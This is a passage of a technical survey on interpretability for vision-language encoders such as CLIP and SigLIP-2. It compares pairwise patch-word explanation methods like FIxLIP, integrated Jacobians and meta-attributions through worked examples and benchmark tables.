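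The model then needs further training, because it learned to produce a different score. For S-MPNet, the rank correlation between cosine scores and human similarity ratings (multiplied by 100) was 85.9 after the changes, compared with 87.6 for the standard model. The adjusted model reached 82.6 with the dot product, which is the score the method explains. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) distinguishes this exact version from the later approximate one, which works on existing models without retraining.

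Whether the missing terms matter depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know which words go with which regions can ignore them. When several captions are compared for one image, the constant and the image's main effect are the same for every caption, so they cancel. The caption's main effect does not cancel, so a caption can score highest partly because it scores well with any image, including a black one. Predicting the score of a masked input requires all the terms.

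Interactions within the image or the caption raise a separate problem that a better baseline cannot solve. The cosine's division by length is enough to create them. Suppose the blank image's embedding and the vectors added by two patches all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The caption is one word, whose embedding points in the same direction as the first patch's vector. With the word visible, the first patch alone gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, the second alone gives 0, and both together give $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. The second patch lowers the score by 0.13 only because it makes the embedding longer, and only if the first patch is visible.

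Integrated Jacobians have no entry for a pair of patches, so this loss must appear in other entries. If each patch's vector grows in proportion along the path, the entry is 0.69 for the first patch with the word and −0.12 for the second patch with the word. A reader could easily mistake the −0.12 for a conflict between the second patch and the word, although the patch's vector is unrelated to the word. If the empty caption always scores 0, FIxLIP at $p = 0.5$ gives −0.065 both to the pair of patches and to the second patch with the word. This is less misleading, but the problem remains because the effect involves three tokens.

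Baniecki and colleagues consider main effects and intra-modal interactions crucial for a faithful explanation. They think integrated Jacobians rank masked inputs poorly because these terms are missing. The algebra supports this explanation, but FIxLIP also differs from integrated Jacobians in other ways. FIxLIP hides input tokens and fits the resulting scores, while integrated Jacobians follow a continuous path through a hidden layer. Refitting FIxLIP with only patch–word terms would help separate the effect of the missing terms from the effect of using gradients.

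### Earlier gradient and bilinear methods

Integrated Jacobians build on integrated gradients, a first-order method from 2017 that also averages derivatives along a straight path. Integrated Hessians, from 2021, extended integrated gradients to pairs by applying the method to its own output. This requires second derivatives of the whole network, which are zero in networks built from the common ReLU function because such networks are piecewise linear. A dual encoder avoids this problem for patch–word pairs because the second derivative of its score is a product of two first derivatives.

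BiLRP (2020) explained similarity models by extending layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of features, one from each input. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backwards through the network, using a specific rule for each kind of layer.

Interaction-CAM uses only the derivatives at the actual input. Moeller and colleagues show that it is the special case of their method with one step and zero baselines. Interaction-CAM is exact for linear encoders. For the text encoder $g = t_1t_2$, both derivatives equal 1 when the two words are visible, so Interaction-CAM gives each patch–word pair 1 point, for a total of 2, which is twice the actual score.

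InteractionLIME belongs with the masking methods. It samples masked inputs and fits the bilinear model

$$u(S) = c + \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}$$

where the sum runs over the visible patches $i$ and visible words $j$. Like integrated Jacobians, it has no main effects and no intra-modal interactions. If every word is hidden, it predicts the same score $c$ for any set of patches. Moeller and colleagues reimplemented it with 1,000 samples, but 196 patches and ten words already require 1,960 coefficients. With fewer observations than unknowns, the result depends partly on the penalty that keeps the coefficients small. They found the fit sensitive to its settings, and suspect that it handled words better than patches because there are far fewer words.

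The simplest earlier method, ITSM, multiplies the final vector of each patch by the final vector of each word, after sending both through CLIP's last linear map. It needs no gradients and no baseline. It would be exact for an encoder that added these vectors, but CLIP takes its embeddings from the class token and the end marker. Training never directly compares the final vectors of ordinary patches and words, so their products may not reflect how the model reached its score.

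### Attributions as a game

Meta-attributions do not require a new way of differentiating the model. For any first-order method, let $\phi_i$ be the attribution of token $i$. Baniecki and colleagues define a game, the metagame, in which the other tokens are the players and the payoff is the attribution of $i$:

$$\nu_i(S) = \phi_i(S\cup\{i\})$$

This is the number that the first-order method gives token $i$ when only $i$ and the tokens in $S$ are visible. The meta-attribution of $j$ to $i$ is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game:

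$$\varphi_{j\to i} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[\nu_i(S\cup\{j\}) - \nu_i(S)\big]$$

The main effect $\varphi_{i\to i}$ is $\nu_i(\varnothing)$, the attribution of $i$ when everything else is hidden. Since Shapley values satisfy efficiency, the main effect and the meta-attributions from all other tokens add up to the original attribution $\phi_i$.

Suppose the first-order method is the Shapley value in the matched cat–dog game. The dog patch has a Shapley value of 1/2 if the word "dog" is visible and 0 otherwise. The meta-attribution of "dog" to the dog patch is therefore 1/2, and those of "cat" and the cat patch are 0. In the swapped game, the 1/2 comes from "cat" instead.

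The earlier comparison of Shapley values with "dog" hidden and visible gave a difference of 1 for this pair. When "dog" was always visible, it could not receive credit, so the patch got the whole point. In the metagame, "dog" remains a player in the underlying Shapley calculation and receives half of the point.

### A worked example of leakage

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the advantage over older methods with the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ and a baseline of zero for both features. The first feature alone contributes $x_1$, and the second alone contributes nothing because the function is 0 whenever $x_1 = 0$. The remaining term is the interaction, $I = x_1x_2^2$. With $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, the function equals 40, of which the interaction accounts for 36.

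The function is 4 with only the first feature present, 0 with only the second, and 40 with both. The first feature adds 4 if it is added before the second and 40 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 22. The second feature's Shapley value is 18. Hiding the second feature reduces the first feature's value to 4, so the first feature's main effect is 4 and the meta-attribution to it is 18. Hiding the first feature reduces the second feature's value to 0, so the second feature's main effect is 0 and the meta-attribution to it is also 18.

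A serial method applies the first-order method to its own output and lets both features vary again. The first feature's Shapley value of 22 becomes the payoff of a second game. This payoff is 0 with neither feature, 4 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 22 with both. The first feature therefore adds 4 or 22, depending on the order, and the method assigns it the average, 13, as its individual effect. The correct individual effect is 4, and the other 9 points belong to the interaction. The method also assigns the second feature an individual effect of 9, although that feature does nothing by itself.

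The table gives results for several methods. Integrated Hessians is a serial method. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by its derivative at the actual input.

| Method | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Effect of 2 on 1 | Effect of 1 on 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| Integrated Hessians | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Meta-Shapley | 4 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 40 |
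| Meta-integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Meta-gradient × input | 4 | 0 | 36 | 72 | 112 |

All three meta-attributions separate the main effects correctly, because they keep the feature being examined visible. Meta-attributions divide up whatever the first-order method produces, including its errors, so the last row sums to 112 instead of 40 because gradient × input gives the two features 40 and 72.

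Baniecki and colleagues call the results directional because the effect of feature 1 on feature 2 can differ from the effect of feature 2 on feature 1. This direction is not necessarily causal. In the row for integrated gradients, the effects are 12 and 24 because the exponent on $x_2$ makes the method assign two-thirds of the interaction to the second feature. With Shapley values as the first-order method, the two effects are always equal.

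### The link to Shapley–Taylor interactions

The equality follows from a theorem. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the main effect $\varphi_{i\to i}$ from Meta-Shapley is the single-token score of the Shapley–Taylor index, and that the two meta-attributions of a pair add up to its Shapley–Taylor interaction:

$$I_{ij} = \varphi_{j\to i} + \varphi_{i\to j}, \qquad \varphi_{j\to i} = \varphi_{i\to j} = \tfrac{1}{2}I_{ij}$$

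The proof divides the game into the effects of single tokens, pairs and larger groups. A group of $m$ tokens with effect $a$ contributes $a/m$ to the Shapley value of each member. In the metagame of token $i$, this $a/m$ appears only when the other $m-1$ members are all visible, so each of them receives an equal share, $a/[m(m-1)]$. The Shapley–Taylor index divides $a$ equally among the group's $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so each pair receives twice that share. In the three-token game with the patch, "white" and "bird", each meta-attribution is 1/6 and each interaction is 1/3, as calculated earlier.

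Meta-Shapley values therefore contain the same information as Shapley–Taylor interactions and have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the eleven workers, each would get a main effect of 0 and a meta-attribution of +0.05 from each colleague, which again has the wrong sign. The theorem includes a similar result for integrated gradients, whose meta-attributions add up to an existing interaction measure called Sum of Powers. The framework's contribution is to extend this treatment to other first-order methods.

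### From saliency maps to patch–word pairs

For contrastive encoders, Baniecki and colleagues treat the caption's words as players and the attribution of an image patch as the payoff. With Grad-ECLIP as the first-order method, they keep the image complete and make a saliency map for every subset of the words. They then calculate each word's Shapley value at each patch from these maps. The three words in "cat and dog" have eight subsets, so eight maps are enough for all 147 patch–word pairs on the 7 × 7 grid.

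This solves the earlier problem of the caption "puppy dog". Suppose the map gives the dog patch an attribution of 1 if at least one word is visible and 0 otherwise. The first word to appear adds 1 and the second adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives each word a meta-attribution of 1/2. The procedure can also calculate the interaction between two words in the metagame, which describes a group of three tokens, such as how "hot" and "dog" together affect the attribution of a patch.

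The number of maps doubles with each word. A ten-word caption needs 1,024, which would take about 20 seconds at Grad-ECLIP's measured speed. Baniecki and colleagues recommend exact calculation for fewer than 20 players and sampling for more. At 19 words, exact calculation needs 524,288 maps, which would take about three hours one at a time. Batching or sampling therefore becomes attractive well before that limit.

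They delete hidden words by default, which moves the remaining words to new positions, but attention masking gave very similar results in their tests. The limits of the first-order method are harder to avoid. With Grad-ECLIP, the meta-attributions add up to the saliency map, not the similarity score. A word can receive a negative meta-attribution if it weakens a patch's positive attribution. But Grad-ECLIP sets negative attributions to zero, so a patch that counts against the caption whichever words are visible has only zero meta-attributions, and the table doesn't show the conflict.

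## Tests of single-token and pairwise explanations

Researchers don't know the true patch–word interactions inside a real encoder, so they test explanations indirectly. They build images for which the correct pairing of words and regions seems obvious, or they hide tokens and check whether the explanation predicts how the score changes. With CLIP, integrated Jacobians do very well on the constructed images but poorly at predicting the effect of hiding tokens, so a method's rank depends heavily on the test.

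### The pointing game

Baniecki and colleagues placed four photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in a two-by-two grid. The caption names one, two, three or all four of the objects. One combination is a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with the words added to the caption one at a time in that order. Ten such combinations, drawn from ten classes with 50 images each, make 500 inputs for each number of objects.

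The measure is pointing game recognition (PGR), the share of an explanation's absolute patch–word weight that has the right sign. A word should have positive interactions with the patches of its own picture and negative ones with the patches of the other three. If $w_{ij}$ is the interaction between patch $i$ and word $j$, and $O_j$ is the set of patches in the picture that word $j$ names, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\sum_j\Big(\sum_{i\in O_j}\max(w_{ij},0) + \sum_{i\notin O_j}\max(-w_{ij},0)\Big)}{\sum_j\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$$

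Main effects and intra-modal interactions do not enter the formula.

The exact pairwise tables for the three cat–dog games have a PGR of 1 in the matched game, 0 in the swapped and 1/2 in the undiscriminating. A perfectly accurate explanation of the swapped model would therefore fail, because a high PGR requires both that the model matches words to the right pictures and that the explanation shows it.

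The table gives the average PGR for two sizes of CLIP and one to four named objects.

| Method | B/32: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | B/16: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
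| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

With one object, the single-token methods score only a little lower than the pairwise ones. With four, every pairwise method scores at least 0.77 and no single-token method exceeds 0.42. Integrated Jacobians score highest on both models when there are two or more objects. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the method's specialisation in patch–word interactions. To save computation, they also limited FIxLIP to those interactions for ViT-B/16.

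The choice of FIxLIP variant matters much less than the move from single tokens to pairs. With four objects, the variants differ by at most 0.05 on either model, and the one that ranks first changes from Shapley interactions on ViT-B/32 to $p=0.5$ on ViT-B/16.

The averages are fairly precise for these inputs, but the inputs cover a narrow range. Each class appears in three to five of the ten combinations, so the same photographs recur. The objects are easy to tell apart and never overlap, and CLIP's tokenizer keeps each class name as a single token. A caption such as "a small white bird behind an elephant" is much harder for the model to process and for the method to explain.

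### How the form of an explanation limits its score

PGR is computed from a value for every patch–word pair, which a saliency map does not provide. Baniecki and colleagues write that they set the interactions of first-order methods to zero for this metric. Taken literally, this would make both the numerator and the denominator zero, so the reported scores must come from a conversion that the paper does not describe.

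The simplest conversion copies the map, giving each patch the same value for every word. If the map has no negative values and the caption has $k$ words, PGR cannot exceed $1/k$, because each patch belongs to at most one of the $k$ named pictures and so at most one of its $k$ copies counts as correct. With four words, every patch belongs to one named picture, so any such map scores exactly 1/4, whether it highlights all four objects neatly or consists of random positive numbers.

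GAME and Grad-ECLIP have no negative values, and their scores fit this account well for two and three objects. With two objects they score 0.41 to 0.45, against a ceiling of 0.50, and with three they score 0.33, which equals the ceiling. With four objects they score 0.26 to 0.28, slightly more than copying allows. This excess appears even on the 14 × 14 grid, which divides evenly between the pictures, so patches that show more than one picture cannot fully explain it. The 7 × 7 grid has 13 such patches out of 49, because the borders between equal-sized pictures run through its middle row and column, and the score there depends on which picture these patches are assigned to.

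Another way of converting single-token values into pair values could produce it. With four objects, if each pair's value were the product of the patch's value and the word's value, and one picture and its word each had twice the value of the others, PGR would be 7/25, or 0.28. This example shows only that such a rule is possible. Adding the two values instead of multiplying them would again give exactly 1/4.

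*Attributions All the Way Down?* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) repeated the test with a different set of ten classes to evaluate meta-attributions. With four objects, GAME and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25 on all four encoders, the score expected from copying. The paper refers to the 2025 protocol and does not explain the conversion either.

Shapley values can exceed $1/k$ because they can be negative. If a patch in the banana picture has a negative value and the conversion copies it to four words, the value is wrong for "banana" and right for the other three. A positive value is right for one word and wrong for three. If $\nu$ is the negative share of the map's absolute weight, then with four objects

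$$\text{PGR} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\nu}{2}$$

Under this rule, about 24% of the weight would have to be negative to produce the Shapley values' score of 0.37 on ViT-B/32, and about 34% to produce their score of 0.42 on ViT-B/16. The higher scores are therefore possible without any information about which word goes with which picture.

A map can also score higher when the caption has fewer words, because a negative value in a picture that the caption does not mention counts as correct for every word. A map with values of equal size everywhere, positive in the named pictures and negative in the others, marks exactly the relevant parts of the image, yet its PGR is 1 with one object, 0.75 with two, 0.5 with three and 0.25 with four. MaskSigLIP, a first-order method that compares each patch's vector with the caption's embedding, came close to this pattern in the 2026 test, scoring 0.89, 0.73,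 0.54 and 0.31 on the larger SigLIP-2 model.

First-order methods thus decline in the pointing game largely because they score tokens singly and cannot represent pairings. The decline illustrates the algebraic point that single-token scores leave pairwise interactions undetermined, but adds little independent evidence for it. The pairwise methods' scores are more informative, because these methods can represent the correct pairing but could still have identified the wrong one. Baniecki and colleagues fairly describe PGR as a sanity check.

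Those high scores also need a suitable baseline. The 2025 paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random baseline, which is correct for random positive numbers. A table with random signs scores 0.5 on average, since half its weight has the correct sign by chance. A table in which every interaction is equally negative scores 0.75, because three of the four pictures do not match a given word. FIxLIP scores 0.75 to 0.81 on ViT-B/16, which looks less impressive against 0.75 than against 0.25.

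PGR alone cannot rule out a bias towards negative interactions in FIxLIP, though this does not mean that its tables are mostly negative. Scoring the positive and negative weight separately would show whether the bias exists. A user needs the positive weight to find the banana.

### Meta-attributions on the same test

The 2026 test compares several first-order methods with their own meta-attributions. One of these methods, MaskCLIP, is the original CLIP version of MaskSigLIP. It passes each patch's value vector from the last attention layer through the rest of the image encoder, as if that patch alone supplied the embedding, and takes the cosine similarity between the result and the caption's embedding. The encoders tested include MetaCLIP-2, a much larger model with about two billion parameters.

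The table shows the PGR of the ordinary map before each arrow and that of the meta-attributions after it. For SigLIP-2, Baniecki and colleagues adapted the first-order methods to the model's architecture.

| Encoder and method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, GAME | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.87 | 0.32 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP | 0.30 → 0.86 | 0.28 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.89 |
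| CLIP ViT-B/16, Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.43 → 0.79 | 0.31 → 0.82 | 0.25 → 0.84 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14, GAME | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.85 | 0.25 → 0.86 |
| MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14, Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.76 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.80 |
| MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14, FIxLIP | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32, GAME | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.39 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.82 |
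| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32, MaskSigLIP | 0.53 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.42 → 0.90 | 0.29 → 0.91 |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32, Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.91 |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32, FIxLIP | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With several objects, the meta-attributions score far above the maps they are built from, and on each encoder the best of them also beats FIxLIP. Those maps come from first-order methods, which seemed to fail because each was used to produce a single map for the whole caption. Running the same methods on different subsets of the words recovers most of the pairing.

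With one object, there are no word pairs, so the meta-attribution is the map for that word minus the map for an empty caption. This subtraction alone raises MaskCLIP's PGR from 0.30 to 0.86. For example, suppose the patches of the right picture have a cosine of 0.25 with the word and all other patches have 0.20. The map's PGR is 0.25/0.85, or 0.29. If every patch has a cosine of 0.22 with the empty caption, the differences are +0.03 in the right picture and −0.02 elsewhere, and PGR rises to 1. Part of MaskCLIP's gain with several objects may therefore also come from subtracting the baseline and the negative values this creates.

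When Baniecki and colleagues used attention masks or filler words instead of deleting words, no score for CLIP or MetaCLIP-2 changed by more than 0.05.

The paper gives no running times in seconds, but describes FIxLIP as orders of magnitude slower than the meta-attributions. This is plausible given the work involved. For a four-word caption, the meta-attributions need only 16 maps, while FIxLIP would encode about 71,000 masked versions of the image on the 14 × 14 grid with the default settings of the 2025 experiments.

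Meta-attributions can only be as good as the underlying method. Baniecki and colleagues omit MaskCLIP for MetaCLIP-2 because they found its maps uninterpretable. They suspect that the model's 32 layers mix information so thoroughly that a patch's value vector no longer describes that patch.

Integrated Jacobians have a similar problem with SigLIP-2. On ViT-B/32, their PGR was 0.51 with one object and 0.46 with four, no better than random signs. On ViT-L/16, it fell from 0.72 to 0.48. Missing main effects cannot explain this, since PGR ignores them. SigLIP-2 has no class token and forms its image embedding with a separate attention step over the patches, so the method may need more adaptation than it received. Its excellent results on CLIP do not necessarily extend to other encoders.

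### Predicting the scores of masked inputs

The pointing game relies on human judgement about the correct pairing. Faithfulness tests instead compare the explanation with the model's behaviour when tokens are hidden. Baniecki and colleagues ran two such tests on 1,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO. They chose the pairs that each CLIP model gave the highest similarity scores, so the results mainly apply to captions that fit their images well.

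In the insertion/deletion test, the explanation has to find the sets of visible tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For each size $k$, let $M_k^{\max}$ be the set of $k$ tokens with the highest predicted score and $M_k^{\min}$ the set with the lowest. The model then scores both sets, and the area between the insertion and deletion curves (AID) adds up the differences:

$$\text{AID} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[v(M_k^{\max}) - v(M_k^{\min})\big]$$

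In a first-order explanation, the best set of each size adds the token with the next-highest value to the previous set, so it contains all the smaller best sets. In a pairwise explanation, a token can be in the best set of one size but not the next, for example when a patch is useful only together with a word that is no longer in the set.

In the matched cat–dog game, the test distinguishes the exact pairwise table from the Shapley values. The table identifies the cat patch and the word "cat" as one of the best sets of two, with a score of 1, and the cat patch and "dog" as one of the worst, with a score of 0. For every other size, all sets of that size have the same score, so AID is 1. The four Shapley values are equal, so they give no reason to prefer one set over another of the same size. Whichever two tokens come first, the remaining two have the same score, so AID is 0, the same as for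 a random ranking.

One example is a photograph of a man and a child smiling at a pizza in a restaurant. With 73% of the input masked, FIxLIP's lowest-scoring set hides the two faces but leaves the words "man", "child" and "smiling" visible. CLIP scores this combination lower than a completely blank input. A first-order method tends to remove the faces and the matching words together, because they all have high values. At the same stage, its set still includes the word "restaurant", and the score stays close to that of the blank input.

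FIxLIP had the highest AID on CLIP ViT-B/32, ahead of GAME, Grad-ECLIP, Shapley and Banzhaf values, and integrated Jacobians. It found both tokens whose removal sharply lowered the score and tokens whose removal raised it. As expected, FIxLIP did better with $p=0.7$ when less than half of the input was hidden, and with $p=0.3$ when more than half was hidden.

The general result also held for CLIP ViT-B/16, although FIxLIP became less faithful as the number of tokens grew. Integrated Jacobians are missing from that comparison because the published code ran out of memory on captions longer than 24 tokens. For SigLIP-2, Baniecki and colleagues tested only versions of FIxLIP, not other methods, on 100 pairs.

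The second test measures faithfulness over typical masks instead of extreme ones. For each image–caption pair, Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks, ranked them by the model's actual score and by the explanation's prediction, and correlated the two rankings. They used ranks because GAME and Grad-ECLIP cannot predict a score directly. FIxLIP did better than the gradient and attention methods, which reached correlations of only about 0.5.

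FIxLIP did best when the test masks had the same $p$ as the masks used to fit it. An explanation fitted at $p=0.7$ predicted the scores of masks drawn at $p=0.3$ much better than one fitted at $p=0.3$ predicted the scores of masks drawn at $p=0.7$. This supports the advice to keep more of the input visible when fitting, since the explanation then loses less accuracy on masks drawn at a different $p$.

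These tests favour FIxLIP by design. Its regression chooses the coefficients that best predict the scores of masked inputs, and the correlation test then draws new masks in the same way, with the same grey patches and attention masks. Success shows that the coefficients generalise to masks outside the sample, which is useful to know because the method summarises $2^{59}$ possible scores with 1,771 coefficients for a ten-word caption and 49 patches. The tests do not show that FIxLIP would still lead if the tester blurred patches or replaced words.

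Integrated Jacobians are at a disadvantage in this test because they were not fitted to its masks. GAME and Grad-ECLIP do not use masked inputs at all.

The comparison between FIxLIP and Banzhaf values is fairer because both come from the same kind of regression on the same kind of masks, and they differ in whether the regression includes pairs. However, the pairwise model contains the additive one as a special case, so with enough samples its expected squared error cannot be larger. The test can therefore only show whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

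Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians fail because they leave out main effects and interactions within a modality. Suppose that revealing the word "pizza" raises the score by 2 points whatever the image shows, while revealing "a" changes nothing. Integrated Jacobians cannot represent this difference because it doesn't depend on any patch. When two masks differ only in which of these words is visible, the method may rank them in the wrong order even if all its patch–word interactions are accurate.

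The pointing game makes this explanation more plausible for CLIP. On ViT-B/32, up to 92% of the method's patch–word weight had the right sign, so the signs are unlikely to be the main problem. The sizes could still be wrong, because PGR would stay the same if every interaction were ten times too large. The faithfulness tests require the interactions to be the right size relative to everything else that affects the score.

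The 2026 paper evaluates meta-attributions on vision–language encoders only with PGR, and they add up to a saliency map rather than to the similarity score. Their lead in the pointing game therefore does not show that they predict the model's output on masked inputs well. Integrated Jacobians on CLIP show that a method can do well in the pointing game without predicting those outputs well.

### Locating objects in photographs

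The pointing game uses artificial grids, but ordinary photographs can serve the same purpose if people have drawn boxes around the objects. The tester picks a word in the caption, adds up its interactions with each patch, and checks whether the positive weight falls inside the right box. Moeller and colleagues use such photographs to study how well CLIP models link phrases to regions, and compare integrated Jacobians with earlier pairwise methods such as ITSM.

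Every method in such a comparison produces a separate heatmap for each phrase, so the output format does not decide the outcome as it does when PGR compares pairs with single-token maps. The photographs and captions are also closer to the inputs that people want to explain. Objects vary in size, overlap and appear in their usual surroundings, and the captions are full sentences.

A localisation test compares an explanation with a box marking where a person sees the object, which may differ from what the model used. If CLIP recognises a boat partly from the water around it, a faithful explanation should give the water some weight, but the test will count that weight as an error. A method that reliably highlights objects would score better even if it described the model less accurately. Localisation results are most useful for choosing a method to find objects, and they count as evidence of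 faithfulness only when a masking test supports them.

Deleting patches can test an explanation for one phrase at a time, provided the tester also controls the caption. In the matched cat–dog game with all four tokens visible, hiding either patch lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the drop does not show which patch belongs to "dog". With "dog" as the only visible word, hiding the dog patch lowers the score from 1 to 0, while hiding the cat patch changes nothing. An explanation that ranks the dog patch first for "dog" passes this test, which relies on the model's behavior and needs no hand-drawn bounding boxes.

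## What pairwise explanations show about CLIP and similar models

In the matched cat–dog game, a wrong pair adds nothing to the score. But in CLIP, when a photograph and its caption contain two objects, the name of one object usually has a negative interaction with the region of the other.

Moeller and colleagues measured this on COCO photographs that show at least two kinds of object, each exactly once. They used integrated Jacobians to sum the interactions between each object's name and the box around that object, and did the same for the name and another object's box. The total was positive for the object's own box in 97.1% of cases. It was negative for the other object's box in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on COCO. A map of Shapley values could not have shown these negative interactions, because in the cat–dog games the map is the same whether wrong pairs add nothing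 or lower the score.

About a third of the wrong pairs are positive. Some may be positive because the objects' boxes overlap. For example, the box around a person holding a racket also contains patches of the racket. But Moeller and colleagues often saw positive wrong pairs in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and tennis courts, where the same objects usually appear together.

These findings concern the signs of interactions, which integrated Jacobians seem to get right more reliably than the sizes on CLIP.

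### One wrong object in the caption

Moeller and colleagues also kept the photograph fixed and changed the caption to a hard negative, which replaces one object with a plausible one that is not in the picture. They wrote such captions by hand for about 100 COCO images, and generated more from a template for HNC (Hard Negative Captions), a dataset built for this purpose. They then checked whether the similarity score fell, and whether the interaction between the replaced word and the original object's box also fell.

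| | Score fell | Interaction with the object's box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC | 89.1% | 74.1% |

This test, unlike masking, uses complete photographs and ordinary sentences, so unrealistic inputs cannot explain the result. On COCO, CLIP nearly always responds to the wrong word, and the explanation nearly always attributes that response to the right place.

The HNC figures are weaker. In at least 15% of the pairs, the score fell although the interaction with the object's box did not, so the drop must have come from elsewhere, such as other regions, other words or the caption's main effect. A fall in the interaction is also weaker evidence than a negative value. If a region's interaction is 6 points with "dog" and 2 with "horse", it has fallen but is still positive, so the region still counts in favour of "horse".

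### Differences between classes and training sets

Moeller and colleagues tested which objects CLIP locates well by calculating the share of a word's positive weight that falls inside the object's bounding box. For a model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, the average share ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats were near the bottom.

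Object size probably accounts for part of this range, since elephants tend to fill more of an image than baseball bats do. A heatmap that spread its weight evenly over the image would score 0.5 for an object whose box fills half the image and 0.05 for one whose box fills a twentieth. Dividing each score by the fraction of the image the box fills would show how much of the difference between classes remains after accounting for size.

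Training data also matters a great deal. The next table gives the median share, in percent, for six encoders before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). All six use 16-pixel patches. The first is OpenAI's original CLIP, and the others were trained on different collections of web images.

| Training data | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
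|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 44.6 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |

Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on the relevant dataset's training images. They used CLIP's ordinary loss and no bounding boxes, so localisation improved as a by-product of matching captions to photographs. In one example, the LAION model missed a clock and gave a surfboard a negative score before fine-tuning, but located both afterwards.

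Moeller and colleagues conclude that the models need explicit exposure to some classes before they link the word firmly to the object. This is plausible for rare objects, but horses, giraffes, benches, aeroplanes and clocks improved most, and a large share of the web's captioned images, on which the model was trained, surely includes many horses. Fine-tuning may instead have adapted the models to the style of COCO's captions. It may also have changed where the network stores information. Integrated Jacobians explain a late hidden layer, so the heatmap would improve if the vector at the horse's position held more of the information about the horse, even if the model relied on the same pixels as before. Comparing the effect of hiding the horse's pixels before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

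### Scenes whose objects occur together

Moeller and colleagues examined the worst cases for three of the models, about 200 per model, in which less than 20% of the positive weight fell inside the box. Roughly half showed scenes whose objects usually occur together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. In the rest, the weight spilled slightly over the edge of the box, the object was partly hidden, the scene was unusual, or the model mistook the object for something else.

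The training loss is a plausible explanation. If nearly every photograph of a baseball bat also shows a player and a field, a model can match the photograph to its caption by recognising any of the three. Linking "bat" to the player barely raises the loss, because few photographs in a batch show one without the other. Moeller and colleagues suggest adding training examples, possibly synthetic, that break up such combinations.

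However, COCO contains many kitchens, streets and sports fields, so these scenes might make up half of the failures even if failures were no more common in them than in other scenes. The positive wrong pairs in the same kinds of scene make a real weakness more likely. Some of these "failures" may also be accurate explanations, if the model uses the field to recognise the bat.

### CLIP and SigLIP compared

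Baniecki and colleagues used FIxLIP and the pointing game to compare encoders. The table gives the average PGR for one to four named objects.

| Size | Encoder | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
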